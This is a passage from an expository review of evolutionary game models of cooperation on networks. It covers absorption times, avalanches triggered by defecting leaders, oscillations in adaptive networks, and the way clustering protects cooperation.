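Another study from Lausanne, *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011), changed the ties instead of the strategies. It began with scale-free networks, on which cooperation does well if the ties are fixed, and then changed the ties at random, regardless of how agents behaved. One version periodically rebuilt the whole network, another swapped the ends of pairs of ties, and a third moved single ties. Even moderate random change reduced cooperation considerably. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation disappeared when ties changed as often as agents revised their strategies.

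Su and colleagues studied whether a single agent's behaviour takes over the population when payoffs matter only slightly, and found that changes unrelated to behaviour can favour cooperation. This seems to contradict Antonioni and Tomassini, but they started with half the agents cooperating, made payoffs matter more, and measured how much cooperation was left. Neither study let agents choose partners, so how much random change the clusters in the trust model could tolerate remains unknown. Real people lose contact with good partners as well as bad ones, but in the trust model, two cooperators who know each other well almost never separate.

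### Mixtures that last a long time and then end

In other models, cooperators and defectors coexist for as long as the simulation runs. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, asked how long such mixtures last. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and a game in which neighbours may contribute to a common pool or stay out of it, using square grids and scale-free networks whose ties never changed.

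The analysis treats a simulation as an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state, which here is a complete list of which agents cooperate. A game with two strategies and N agents has 2^N states, or 65,536 for 16 agents. Agents copy each other by the Fermi rule and there is no mutation, so a population that reaches full cooperation or full defection stays there. Every other state has some chance, however small, of leading to one of these two through a series of copying decisions, so every mixture must eventually end.

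The important quantity is the expected time to absorption, when all agents use the same strategy. A Markov chain with four agents shows how to calculate it. Suppose exactly one agent switches strategy at each step. If two agents cooperate, the next step leads to one or three cooperators with equal probability. If one or three cooperate, the rarer strategy has an advantage, as in the snowdrift game, so the population returns to two cooperators with probability 2/3 and becomes uniform with probability 1/3.

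Let t₂ be the expected number of steps from the even split, and t₁ the expected number from a three-to-one split. Then

t₂ = 1 + t₁

t₁ = 1 + (2/3)t₂

which gives t₂ = 6 and t₁ = 5. This mixture does not last long. But in a larger population, luck has to push the mixture further against the same resistance. If the population moves back towards an even split with probability 2/3 at every step, the expected time from an even split in a population of N is 4(2^(N/2) − 1) − 3N/2 steps.

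The table compares this case with two others. In one, neither strategy has an advantage. In the other, the more common strategy has the advantage, so the population moves away from an even split with probability 2/3.

| Agents | Rarer strategy has the advantage | No advantage | Commoner strategy has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 steps | 25 | 11 |
| 20 | 4,062 | 100 | 26 |
| 40 | 4.2 million | 400 | 56 |
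| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,500 | 146 |

When the rarer strategy has the advantage, doubling the population roughly squares the time until the mixture ends. Suppose a researcher runs this chain for 10,000 steps per agent. With 20 agents, the mixture would almost certainly end during the run. With 40 agents, it would end in about 9% of runs, and with 100 agents, practically never. The researcher would probably call the mixture stable in the two larger populations, although it will eventually end in those too.

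The table also shows why a small change in the game can greatly affect the waiting time. Raising the probability of moving back towards an even split from 1/2 to 2/3 multiplies the waiting time by about 10,000 with 40 agents and by nearly two trillion with 100.

Cheng and colleagues also found a sudden rise in simulations: as they varied the payoffs, the average time to reach a uniform population increased sharply around critical values. This happened in all three games on the grid, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the common-pool game on scale-free networks. They infer that an infinitely large population would undergo a true phase transition, an abrupt change like the freezing of water.

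Cheng and colleagues explain the rise using ρ, the factor by which the chance of still being in a mixed state shrinks at each step in the long run. The expected time to absorption is approximately 1/(1 − ρ), so it grows very large as ρ approaches 1. In the chain with four agents, the chance of still being mixed falls by a third every two steps, so ρ is about 0.816 and the estimate is 5.4 steps, close to the exact values of 5 and 6. For the snowdrift game on grids of 9 and 16 agents, the estimates were close to the averages from 1,000 simulations. In these small populations, the sharp rise appeared only as the noise in copying approached zero.

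Cheng and colleagues call a long-lived mixture of cooperators and defectors a quasi-equilibrium. In a single run, the share of cooperators can fluctuate widely. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the share quickly reaches a level and stays there for a long time, then gradually moves to its final value as more runs end in full cooperation or full defection. To calculate that long-lasting level, they changed the rules so that a population that became uniform immediately returned to its previous state. In the snowdrift game with 36 agents, the average in this modified process settled at the same level.

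A quasi-equilibrium is almost the opposite of the pseudo-equilibrium in the trust model, because agents change strategy constantly and only the average holds still.

### Whether long-lived is good enough

Cheng and colleagues argue that many researchers have mistaken quasi-equilibria for real equilibria, and cite ten earlier works as examples. Researchers in this field commonly run a simulation for 10,000 generations and report the average level of cooperation over the next 1,000 as the stable level. Luthi and colleagues used a similar procedure to get their mixed results.

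The criticism is correct as a matter of definition, but how much it matters depends on population size. Calling a mixture of several thousand agents stable does little harm if it would last longer than the age of the universe. In a group of 20, the same error could be serious, because the mixture might end within the period of interest. A level of cooperation from a large simulation therefore can't be applied to a small group without checking how long it would last there. Cheng and colleagues also overstate how far earlier researchers ignored the problem. They themselves cite work on how long snowdrift populations take to reach a uniform state on scale-free networks, and Pestelacci and colleagues chose the term "pseudo-equilibrium" to avoid claiming too much.

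A long-lived mixture of cooperators and defectors can be better evidence that cooperation persists than a permanent state of full cooperation, because cooperators in the mixture survive constant exposure to defectors. In the trust model, full cooperation lasts forever because there are no defectors. If rare mutations occurred in both models, the mixture would hardly change, because it already contains defectors, but the fully cooperative state would then have to withstand defectors, which it has not yet been shown to do.

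Cheng and colleagues' results do not carry over directly to networks whose ties change, because a state would then have to include the network as well as the strategies. Sixteen agents have 120 possible ties, which allow about 10³⁶ different networks even before adding levels of trust, so the exact calculation is infeasible.

The simple chain still suggests what to expect when ties change fast enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The more common strategy then has the advantage, as in the last column of the table, so mixed populations quickly become uniform. This is consistent with the trust model, where every run became uniform within the time limit. The same advantage protects a uniform population. In this chain, a single defector among cooperators takes over with a probability of 1 in 62 when there are 10 agents, 1 in 2,046 when there are 20, and about 1 in 2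 million when there are 40.

That protection depends on a defector being at a disadvantage from the moment it appears. In the hand calculation, the defector at first earned twice as much as its neighbours, and at q = 0.2 they were always more likely to copy it than to cut it off.

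## What happens when the best-connected cooperator defects

The more cooperating partners a cooperator has, the more it gains by defecting, so the most dangerous single defection in a settled network is usually that of the best-connected cooperator. In *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2004) forced that cooperator to defect in a simulated population that had stopped changing.

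### The model

There are 10,000 agents with an average of eight ties each, placed at random, and 60% of the agents start as cooperators. The payoffs are the ones Nowak and May used: R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation T between 1 and 2 (the article calls it b). A cooperator therefore earns one point from each cooperating partner, a defector earns T points from each, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Every step has three stages:

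1. Each agent plays all its neighbours and adds up its earnings.
2. All agents update their strategies at once by the copy-the-best rule.
3. An agent that has just copied a defecting neighbour cuts its tie to that neighbour with probability p and forms a tie to a random agent, who cannot refuse.

In the model, only ties between two defectors can break, so an agent cannot leave a defector and keep cooperating. A tie between a cooperator and a defector stays in place because only one of the two partners would want to leave.

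Each run ended either in full defection or in a settled state with a large majority of cooperators, who averaged more than 80% of the population even with the temptation T close to 2. With fixed ties, cooperation nearly vanished at that value of T. The value of p mainly affected how long the population took to settle. *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues, 2007) reports settling times of about 10 steps for p = 1 and about 1,000 for p = 0.01.

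### When a population with defectors stops changing

In the trust model of Pestelacci and colleagues, strategies stopped changing in the prisoner's dilemma only when everyone used the same one. Here a population can settle with defectors still in it. Zimmermann and colleagues give the exact condition for a settled state with cooperators, which has two parts:

- No two defectors share a tie.
- Wherever a cooperator has a defecting neighbour, the defector earns more than that cooperator but less than the cooperator whom that cooperator copies.

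The first part stops ties from moving. The second stops strategies from changing, because the defector has no richer neighbour to copy and the exploited cooperator copies a richer neighbour who also cooperates.

Suppose a hub has ten cooperating partners, and six of them are also tied to one defector. There are no other ties.

| Agent | Earns at T = 1.5 | Earns at T = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 10 | 10 |
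| Defector | 9 | 10.2 |
| Cooperator tied to both | 1 | 1 |

At T = 1.5 the condition holds, since 10 > 9 > 1. The six exploited cooperators copy the hub and keep cooperating, so the defector can exploit them forever. The condition fails once T exceeds 10/6, about 1.67. At T = 1.7 the defector is the richest agent in the group, so the six copy it and defect.

If ties are fixed, the hub then earns 4 from its remaining cooperators, each of the six new defectors earns 1.7 from the hub, and the original defector earns nothing. The six therefore copy the hub and cooperate again. This restores the original defector's payoff, and the cycle repeats every two steps.

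With p = 1, the six also move their ties away from the defector they copied, which leaves it with no partners. Each of the six now has the hub and one stranger as partners and earns at most 3.4. That is less than the hub's 4, so they return to cooperation, unless a stranger is a defector earning more than 4. Eguíluz and colleagues suggest that although rewiring at first helps defectors find new victims, it helps cooperation in their simulations because partners who imitate a successful defector then cut their ties to it.

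As with active linking, the protection depends on agents comparing total earnings. If they compared average earnings per tie, a cooperator could never out-earn a defector whose partners all cooperate, so no mixture of the two strategies could satisfy the condition.

### Leaders and their followers

Arrows drawn from each cooperator to the neighbour it copies form trees. The cooperator at the top of each tree earns more than all its neighbours, and Eguíluz and colleagues call it a leader. Most other agents are "conformists", cooperators who have a neighbour that earns more but keep cooperating because that neighbour cooperates too. In one run with T = 1.75, the tree below the top leader contained about half the population.

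Defectors earned more on average than cooperators in these settled populations. They still did not spread, because agents copy their richest neighbour rather than the strategy with the higher average payoff, and the richest agents were cooperators.

Leaders gain ties as defectors search for partners. A defector that moves a tie to a higher-earning leader copies the leader and becomes a cooperator, and the leader keeps the new tie. But if the defector earns more than the leader, the leader copies it and defects, and defection can spread down the tree.

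*Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (2001), by the same three researchers, reports how well connected the leaders became in an earlier version of the model. The last column of the table shows what the leader would earn in the first step after defecting, which is its number of ties multiplied by T.

| T | Leader's ties and earnings | Best-connected defector's earnings | Leader's earnings if it defected |
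|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 29.7 |
| 1.55 | 54.1 | 18.3 | 83.9 |
| 1.95 | 72.1 | 27.4 | 140.6 |

A leader thus earns at least twice as much as the best-connected defector, which gives its followers a good margin of safety. But if the leader defects, the same ties make its defection very attractive to copy. An ordinary cooperator with eight cooperating partners would earn only 12.4 by defecting at T = 1.55, and any partner with a richer cooperating neighbour would not copy it. This fits Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that switching a non-leader usually caused a short disturbance, after which the population returned to its steady state.

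Hubs can protect cooperators under this copying rule even without rewiring. In *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) randomly assigned eight fixed ties to each of 10,000 agents. When the temptation to defect was about 1.55 or higher, only about one agent in a thousand still cooperated at the end. The surviving clusters were mostly stars, in which a central cooperator had eight cooperating neighbours, or pairs of such stars joined at their centres.

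At T = 1.7, a single star of cooperators survives a defection by an outer member but not by its centre. An outer member that defects earns 1.7 from the centre, sees that the centre earns 7, and cooperates again. If the centre defects, it earns 13.6, all eight neighbours copy it, and the cluster is gone after one step.

### Switching the top earner

For the test, Zimmermann and colleagues set T to 1.7 and kept the ties fixed for the first 200 steps, during which cooperation stayed low. They then allowed rewiring with p = 1. Between about steps 220 and 300, the share of cooperators swung widely, then settled at a high level. At step 500, they switched the highest-earning cooperator to defection.

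Defection then spread widely through the network. In the small example, a hub that defects at T = 1.7 earns 17, and all ten of its partners copy it at once. At the next step, none of them has a cooperating neighbour to copy, so cooperation can return only from elsewhere in the network. In the simulation, defection also spread from neighbour to neighbour along the trees of imitation, and other leaders earned less as their partners defected.

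Defectors also lost their income in the avalanche because they ran out of cooperators to exploit. Any leader that still had cooperating partners could then become the richest agent again. Defectors searching for partners found such leaders, copied them and added to their ties. Some of these recoveries failed when a defector became richer than the leader, which started another avalanche. After several large swings, the population settled into a new state with high cooperation.

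In *Cooperation, social networks, and the emergence of leadership in a prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmermann and Eguiluz (2005) describe such cascades as oscillations between nearly full defection and full cooperation. They conclude that leaders sustain cooperation and that disturbing the leaders makes it unstable.

### How often cooperation comes back

The 2004 article illustrates the test with a single run, which shows that recovery is possible but not how likely it is. The 2001 paper also shows one recovery, at T = 1.75 and p = 0.05. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, cascades that began when a defector became richer than the leader ended in high cooperation "in most cases", but some ended in full defection, after which cooperation cannot return without a mutation.

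Eguíluz and colleagues give failure rates only for populations that started from a random arrangement, not for settled ones that lost a leader. At T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, 6% of runs with 10,000 agents ended in full defection, compared with 80% of runs with 1,000 agents. An avalanche also leaves the network disordered, with few cooperators, so smaller populations are probably less likely to recover from one. These figures don't give a recovery rate, however, because the runs started with 60% cooperators and an avalanche can leave far fewer.

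The result also depends on the model's rules. Under the copy-the-best rule, every neighbour of a defecting leader switches at once unless it has an even richer cooperating neighbour. A rule with weaker selection would give the neighbours time to react. Cooperators in this model also can't leave a defecting leader. Eguíluz and colleagues expect that letting them leave would increase cooperation and might limit the crises. Tomassini and colleagues' hub-switching test, in which cooperators could leave defectors, is consistent with this, but recovery is easier in the snowdrift game they used.

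A leader can also disappear instead of defecting. *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack* (Perc, 2009) found that cooperation withstood the random removal of agents very well but declined quickly when the best-connected agents were removed. *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) found that adding new agents did not fully compensate for the targeted removal of hubs.

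All these disturbances are deliberate. When Zimmermann and colleagues added continuous noise to their model, avalanches began spontaneously, without anyone singling out the leader, and weakened the cooperative phase. In the 2001 version, where the noise consisted of random agents switching strategy, cooperation survived at nearly all temptation values between 1 and 2 if the switches were rare enough. More frequent switches made full defection more likely, because a new leader could be displaced before cooperation had recovered.

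### Avalanches among agents who can retaliate

In *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks*, Holger Ebel and Stefan Bornholdt also disturbed settled cooperative networks, but their agents can respond to defection without leaving. Neighbours play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember each other's last move. One available strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

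In this model, a random agent occasionally tries a random strategy, rather than copying another agent, and keeps it only if its own payoff rises. Agents also try random new partners. If a new tie raises an agent's average payoff, the agent keeps that tie and drops its worst partner. The population settles when no agent can gain by changing its strategy or a partner, which Ebel and Bornholdt call a network Nash equilibrium. The settled populations were cooperative and mostly played tit for tat. This equilibrium is a stricter standard than the condition in Zimmermann's model, where a cooperator with any cooperating partner would immediately earn more by defecting.

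Ebel and Bornholdt then gave one randomly chosen agent a random strategy and counted how many strategy changes followed before the population settled again. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, 500 agents and an average of five ties, the size of these avalanches depended on the temptation:

- Up to about 4.8, a few changes were usually enough to restore an equilibrium.
- Around 5, avalanches had no typical size. The probability of an avalanche of size M fell in proportion to M to the power of −1.35, so one of 100 changes was only about 22 times rarer than one of 10.
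- From about 5.2 upwards, very large avalanches were much more common.

An ordinary agent can therefore set off a large avalanche if the temptation is high enough, even when partners can retaliate. The same ranges appeared on fixed networks with the same average number of ties, so rewiring did little to contain the avalanches.

Their earlier study of fixed networks, *Co-evolutionary games on networks* (2002), also found that agents with many ties stabilised cooperation, as in Zimmermann's model. But universal defection was easier to escape. A small disturbance could move the population to tit for tat, whereas in Zimmermann's model a lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and copies one of them.

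### The same level of cooperation on a different network

In both models, cooperation can return to a high level after an avalanche while the network changes. Zimmermann and colleagues say the network reorganises completely after the leader switches to defection. The rules make it hard for the old leader to regain its place. When p = 1, every neighbour that copies the leader's defection also cuts its tie to the leader, so a leader with more than fifty ties can lose nearly all of them in one step. According to the 2001 paper, if any cooperators survive such a cascade, the new leader starts with fewer ties than the old one had.

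Ebel and Bornholdt's networks changed more gradually. Over many disturbances at a temptation of 5, the average number of ties per agent stayed at 5, but the variance rose from 5 to about 19. Some agents became much better connected than before, although the population kept returning to an equilibrium.

The state before the leader's switch was not stable by Taylor and Jonker's definition, because the population did not return to it and instead moved to a different state with a similar level of cooperation. Cooperation persisted in the sense that the population eventually became highly cooperative again, but not in the sense that most agents kept cooperating throughout.

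The share of cooperators is a poor measure of what else survived an avalanche. If 95% of agents cooperate both before and after it, at least 90% must be cooperators at both times, so the two groups are largely the same. Yet nearly all of them may have defected in between, and few may still have the same partners. Eguíluz and his co-authors use scientific collaboration as their running example. After such an avalanche, a research field could be as collaborative as before, even though most of its original partnerships had ended and its most sought-after collaborator had lost nearly all their partners.

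## How established cooperation can collapse without a large shock

To disrupt a settled population, Zimmermann and colleagues forced its best-connected cooperator to defect. In other models, a much smaller disturbance, such as one ordinary agent changing strategy, is enough because a long period of cooperation has already changed the network in ways that help defectors.

### Sudden defection after long cooperation

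Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2009), in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, simulated 100,000 agents playing a snowdrift game on a network with a million ties, an average of 20 per agent. If at least one of two partners cooperates, both receive a benefit b = 1. A lone cooperator bears the full cost, c = 0.8, while two cooperators split it equally.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
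|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A defector earns | 1 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a well-mixed population would settle with a third of the agents cooperating.

Each step of the simulation picks one tie at random. With probability p, one of the two partners moves the tie to a random new partner. Otherwise, one of them copies the other's strategy. The Fermi formula determines who keeps the tie or whose strategy prevails, using the average earnings of all cooperators and all defectors rather than those of the two partners. Zschaler and colleagues justify this by noting that people also learn how successful a behaviour is from mass media and other sources outside their own circle.

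Earnings affect rewiring much more strongly than they affect copying. If cooperators earn 0.1 more than defectors on average, a cooperator that competes with a defector for their tie keeps it 95% of the time. When one copies the other, the cooperator is copied only 50.25% of the time.

When rewiring is slow, cooperators and defectors coexist at a steady level. Above a critical value of p, the share of cooperators starts to oscillate, and the swings become larger and slower as p rises. At high values of p, almost the whole population cooperates for long periods between sudden episodes of defection.

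An upswing begins when cooperators happen to earn slightly more than defectors. The cooperators then keep nearly all the ties they contest and move many of those ties to other cooperators, which raises their earnings further. Defectors gradually copy the cooperators.

The payoffs may explain why the upswing ends. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator with 20 ties earns 12. A defector earns 1 per tie, so defectors do worse on average as long as they have fewer than 12 ties each. While cooperators have the advantage, they take ties from defectors, and rewiring alone would leave each defector with about 10. But a cooperator that copies a defector keeps its 20 ties. If only one other defector is left, with 10 ties, the two now earn 14 on average. Since agents judge a strategy by its average earnings, the newcomer's earnings immediately help every defector. Defectors now take ties from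 cooperators, and more cooperators copy them.

In this model, full cooperation is a saddle point, a state that a system approaches from some directions and leaves in others. A population approaches full cooperation if its last defectors have few ties and moves away if they have many, so even a small disturbance can move it away.

Zschaler and colleagues also derived equations for a very large population. When p is high enough, the population follows a homoclinic loop, a closed path that leaves full cooperation, passes through widespread defection and returns to full cooperation. The population slows almost to a stop near full cooperation, which is a saddle point, so at a random time it would almost certainly be fully cooperative.

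Chance eventually pushes a finite population away from the saddle point. The collapses come at irregular intervals, which lengthen as the population grows. Small populations, of up to about 100 agents, can instead lose their last defector and then stay fully cooperative, because the model has no mutation. In the model of Eguíluz and colleagues, by contrast, smaller populations were more likely to end in full defection.

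These results depend on the game and its payoffs. Cooperation recovers more easily in a snowdrift game than in a prisoner's dilemma, and full cooperation is properly stable if the cost is low enough relative to the benefit.

When agents judged the strategies only by the earnings of nearby agents, cooperation still oscillated, but the swings were smaller than with population-wide information, and they grew as agents took in a wider neighbourhood. Zschaler and colleagues think that purely local information lets a few agents collect many ties, and that the resulting star-shaped networks steady the population. They do not regard population-wide information as essential, however, because Szolnoki and Perc found a similar transition in a model with local rules and a limit on each agent's ties.

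### How prosperity lets defectors in

Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues (2011), in *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks*, found repeated collapses in a prisoner's dilemma where agents never change their strategy or choose to leave a partner. The population changes only as agents come and go. At each step:

1. A newcomer picks a role model, with a probability proportional to (1 + δ) raised to the power of the role model's payoff.
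2. The newcomer copies the role model's strategy, or adopts the other strategy with a small probability u.
3. It forms a tie to the role model with probability p, and to each of the role model's partners with probability q.
4. A random agent leaves, and its ties disappear.

In the main example, the population consisted almost entirely of cooperators most of the time, but defectors repeatedly took over for short periods. The example used 100 agents, with b/c = 3, δ = 0.01, p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and u = 0.0001.

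Cooperation makes the network denser. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with 20 cooperating partners earns 40 and one with 10 earns 20, so newcomers are 1.22 times as likely to choose the first as a role model. Newcomers so tend to copy the contacts of well-connected agents, while the agents that leave have only an average number of ties. Among defectors everyone earns nothing, so newcomers choose role models at random and the network thins out.

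Density in turn helps defectors. Suppose one defector appears in a network where every agent has four ties. The defector earns 12 and each of its partners earns 5, so a newcomer is only 1.07 times as likely to copy the defector as to copy any one of those partners. If every agent has 60 ties, the defector earns 180 and each partner earns 117, and the ratio rises to 1.87. Each newcomer that copies the defector also inherits many of the defector's ties to cooperators.

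When cooperation collapsed, defectors took over before the network broke up, so a network can look intact after cooperation has gone. The delay was longer when newcomers copied more of their role models' contacts. During recoveries, the network grew back at the same pace as the number of cooperators.

For the case where payoffs have very little influence, Cavaliere and colleagues calculated when cooperators outnumber defectors on average over the long run. In a large population with rare mutation, this requires

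b/c > (3 + 3v + v²) / (2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q)

The table gives the formula's results for 100 agents. The middle column shows how many ties agents would have if payoffs had no influence and p = 0.6, calculated with another of their formulas.

| q | Average number of ties | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.85 | 3.7 | 1.07 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 54 | 15.8 |

Full cooperation can be unstable even when this condition is met. In the main example, b/c is nearly three times the required 1.07, yet cooperation collapses from time to time. Cooperators are in the majority on average because the collapses are short.

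In the simulations, Cavaliere and colleagues also found a trade-off between stability and prosperity, measured as the population's total payoff relative to that of a fully connected network of cooperators. At q = 0.6, cooperators formed many separate groups, so defectors had difficulty spreading. The population switched between full cooperation and full defection about a hundred times less often than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75, but agents had few partners and earned little. (At q = 0.3, they had so few ties that payoffs could hardly affect whom newcomers copied, so many of the switches were probably due to chance.) Prosperity peaked at a value of q above 0.6, close to where the population switched most often. When q was close to 1, the network behaved like a well-mixed population and defectors dominated.

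Cavaliere and colleagues compare the cycle to one in colonies of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Cooperating cells produce an adhesive that holds a film of bacteria together, and mutants that don't produce it spread until the film falls apart. The surviving cooperators can later rebuild the film.

A similar cycle appears in *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph*, where agents who earn more can join more groups. The parameter a sets how many groups a given payoff allows. At a = 0.8, cooperation rose and fell repeatedly at every benefit level reported in detail. Cooperators earned well and joined more groups, which brought them into contact with more defectors. As cooperation declined, earnings fell and agents had to leave groups. Cooperators then survived in small clusters and started to expand again, but sometimes they died out during the decline, which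 ended the cycle.

With a = 0.5 and one intermediate level of benefit, however, the cooperators formed a dense cluster in which agents belonged to more than 30 groups on average. Many defectors were isolated and earned too little to get back in, and the population stopped changing. Density therefore endangers cooperation only if defectors can reach the dense part of the network.

### Slower recovery as a warning

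Researchers later used the newcomer model to look for signs that cooperation is about to become vulnerable. They removed mutation, let a network of 100 cooperators develop for 1,000 steps, added a single defector and waited until one strategy disappeared. They repeated this 20,000 times at each value of q.

The defector always failed over a wide range of q, but above a threshold its chance of taking over rose steeply. The threshold was lower when payoffs had more influence on whom newcomers copied. Restoring cooperation was harder than losing it, since a lone cooperator placed among defectors was never certain to take over, even at low q.

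As q approached the threshold, failed invasions took longer to die out. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. Invasions also reached a higher peak number of defectors, agents had more ties on average, and ties between cooperators became less common relative to ties between cooperators and defectors.

The average number of ties was the most consistent of these signs, but when payoffs had little influence, it was accurate only close to the threshold. It would also be the easiest to observe, because the others require knowing which agents defect. But a rising number of ties is an ambiguous warning, because it also accompanies growing prosperity.

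All these signs indicate that a population is becoming easier to invade. They can't predict when a defector will succeed, because the timing in a vulnerable population depends on luck and on when a defector appears.

### When linking habits evolve

In the newcomer model, the probabilities p and q don't change. In *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (2018), Erol Akçay, a biologist at the University of Pennsylvania, let the way individuals form ties evolve along with their strategies. According to Penn Today, the university's news site, new individuals in this model can form ties to their parent's partners and to random others, with a separate probability for each. A cooperator provides a fixed total benefit, split among its partners, so each receives less when there are more of them. Defectors receive benefits from cooperating partners but provide none.

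Cooperation was more likely to emerge when individuals formed few random ties, because their partners were then often close relatives. The probability of forming ties to a parent's partners had relatively little effect, although the corresponding probability, q, was crucial in Cavaliere and colleagues' model.

Once cooperation was common, individuals no longer gained much by being selective about their ties, because almost any stranger would cooperate. Akçay compares this to a time when "everyone is handing out candy" and it makes sense to collect from everybody. Random ties therefore became more common, cooperators increasingly formed ties to defectors, and cooperation declined.

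This incentive can be strong. Suppose everyone cooperates, has ten ties and divides ten units of benefit equally among them, so that each tie brings in one unit. An individual that adds five random ties receives 10/11 of a unit from each new partner, and its income rises from 10 to about 14.5. If everyone does the same, each tie brings in only two thirds of a unit and all incomes return to 10, but the added ties have connected many unrelated individuals.

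Akçay found that cooperation was less likely to collapse if maintaining ties reduced individuals' payoffs, as when primates have to spend time grooming each other. In the calculation, if each tie reduced the payoff by half a unit, further ties would bring no net benefit once everyone had about 19, and at 0.95 units even the first additional tie would bring none. Cooperation could also last if its benefits were large enough.

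Pacheco and colleagues showed that when linking habits are fixed, fast tie changes can protect cooperation against small invasions by defectors. If the habits evolve, that protection can weaken while nearly everyone is still cooperating, so a population that withstands a defector today might not withstand one after many more generations of cooperation.

### Separate groups can limit the damage

Some researchers conclude that a well-organised network makes cooperation last. Zhang and colleagues argue that cooperators in established clusters keep defectors out by replacing partners who defect. Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, tested a much larger disturbance, in which many agents across the network defect at once, as people might during a famine or recession.

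The agents in this model are conditional cooperators, and their ties are fixed. An agent cooperates if the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous step meets a threshold. At first everyone cooperates. The simulation then forces a random set of agents to defect for six steps, after which they follow the same rule as everyone else. Spencer counts the outcome as a catastrophic collapse if fewer than 15% of the agents cooperate in the end.

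The starting networks had five or twenty separate groups of ten agents, with each agent tied to all the others in its group. Spencer then moved more and more ties to random agents, which lowered the clustering coefficient.

Suppose 50 agents are split into five separate groups, the threshold is 80%, and 10 of the agents are forced to defect. Each agent has nine neighbours and cooperates only if at least eight of them do. A group with one forced defector keeps cooperating, and the defector rejoins the others afterwards. A group with two or more collapses permanently. On average, about 35% of the groups survive.

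If the same number of ties connected agents at random, more than half of the remaining cooperators would have at least two forced defectors as neighbours and defect in the next step. Hardly any agents would then have eight cooperating neighbours, and cooperation would disappear. Separate groups are protected because defection can't spread from one to another.

In Spencer's simulations, more clustered networks could withstand larger disturbances, but only above a critical level of clustering. In populations of 50, that level was a clustering coefficient of about 0.35 when the threshold was 60%, and about 0.75 when the threshold was 80%. When agents needed only a few cooperating neighbours, cooperation was so robust that clustering made no difference. The pattern was similar in a network of 1,421 Norwegian company board members, whose ties Spencer rewired in the same way.

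It also appeared among "moody" conditional cooperators, who need more encouragement to cooperate if they defected in the previous step. Agents with very high thresholds made these populations fragile. When such agents made up a fifth of a population of 200, a disturbance that hit 30% of the population made cooperation collapse unless the clustering coefficient was above about 0.7.

Separation between groups protects cooperation, as it did at q = 0.6 in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues. A high clustering coefficient is not enough by itself. If all 50 agents in the example were tied to each other, the coefficient would be 1, its maximum. With 10 forced defectors, each of the other 40 agents would have 39 cooperating neighbours out of 49, just under 80%, and everyone would defect.

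Spencer also used the model to reinterpret an experiment by Siddharth Suri and Duncan Watts, who found that the shape of the network had no significant effect on how much people contributed to a common pool. About 45% of players contributed at most half their points in the first round. With that many initial defectors and a threshold of 80%, the model predicts that cooperation falls to 30% or less in 89.5% of runs on separate groups and 99.5% of runs on a random network. A few sessions per network would be unlikely to reveal that difference. With 20% initial defectors, the figures would be 11% and 72%. However, Spencer chose the 80% threshold because it produced a collapse like the one in the experiment, so the agreement doesn't test the model.

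Spencer's criterion for survival is also lenient, since a population that falls from 100% cooperation to 20% still counts as having avoided a catastrophic collapse. More importantly, agents in this model do not respond to payoffs. A forced defector goes back to cooperating if enough of its neighbours do, even if defecting gave it a higher payoff, and no other agent copies it for its success. The results therefore show how cooperation can survive temporary hardship, but they do not cover agents who exploit others for as long as they benefit from it.

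### Why some models settle and others cycle

Whether cooperation can cycle depends partly on how many quantities change over time. If the share of cooperators alone determines what happens next, a population at a given share always moves in the same direction. It can't pass through 60% on the way up and again on the way down, so apart from random fluctuations it has to settle. Zschaler and colleagues note that the simplest approximation of their model, which tracks only the share of cooperators, cannot reproduce the oscillations. They also had to track the number of ties among cooperators, among defectors, and between the two groups.

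Pacheco and colleagues assume that ties adjust fully before anyone changes strategy, which leaves the share of cooperators as the only variable. Their equations can therefore have stable states with thresholds between them, but cannot produce cycles, whatever the payoffs. Cooperation settles in their theory partly because they assume that ties adjust this quickly.

In recent models of environmental feedback, cooperation improves the players' surroundings, such as a shared pasture, and better surroundings make defection more attractive. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, assume that payoffs respond immediately to the current share of cooperators. That share is again the only changing quantity, so the population always settles. If the game is a prisoner's dilemma when everyone cooperates, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, cooperation in their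 model settles at exactly 50% from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors.

Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026), in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, model a fixed network in which each tie is either rich or depleted. On a rich tie the partners play a prisoner's dilemma, and on a depleted tie each does better to cooperate. Cooperation tends to make ties rich and defection tends to deplete them, but the change takes time. In well-mixed populations, this feedback could produce lasting oscillations. It could also make both full cooperation and full defection stable, so that the outcome depended on the starting point. In sparse networks, the oscillations could die down and leave a steady, intermediate level of cooperation.

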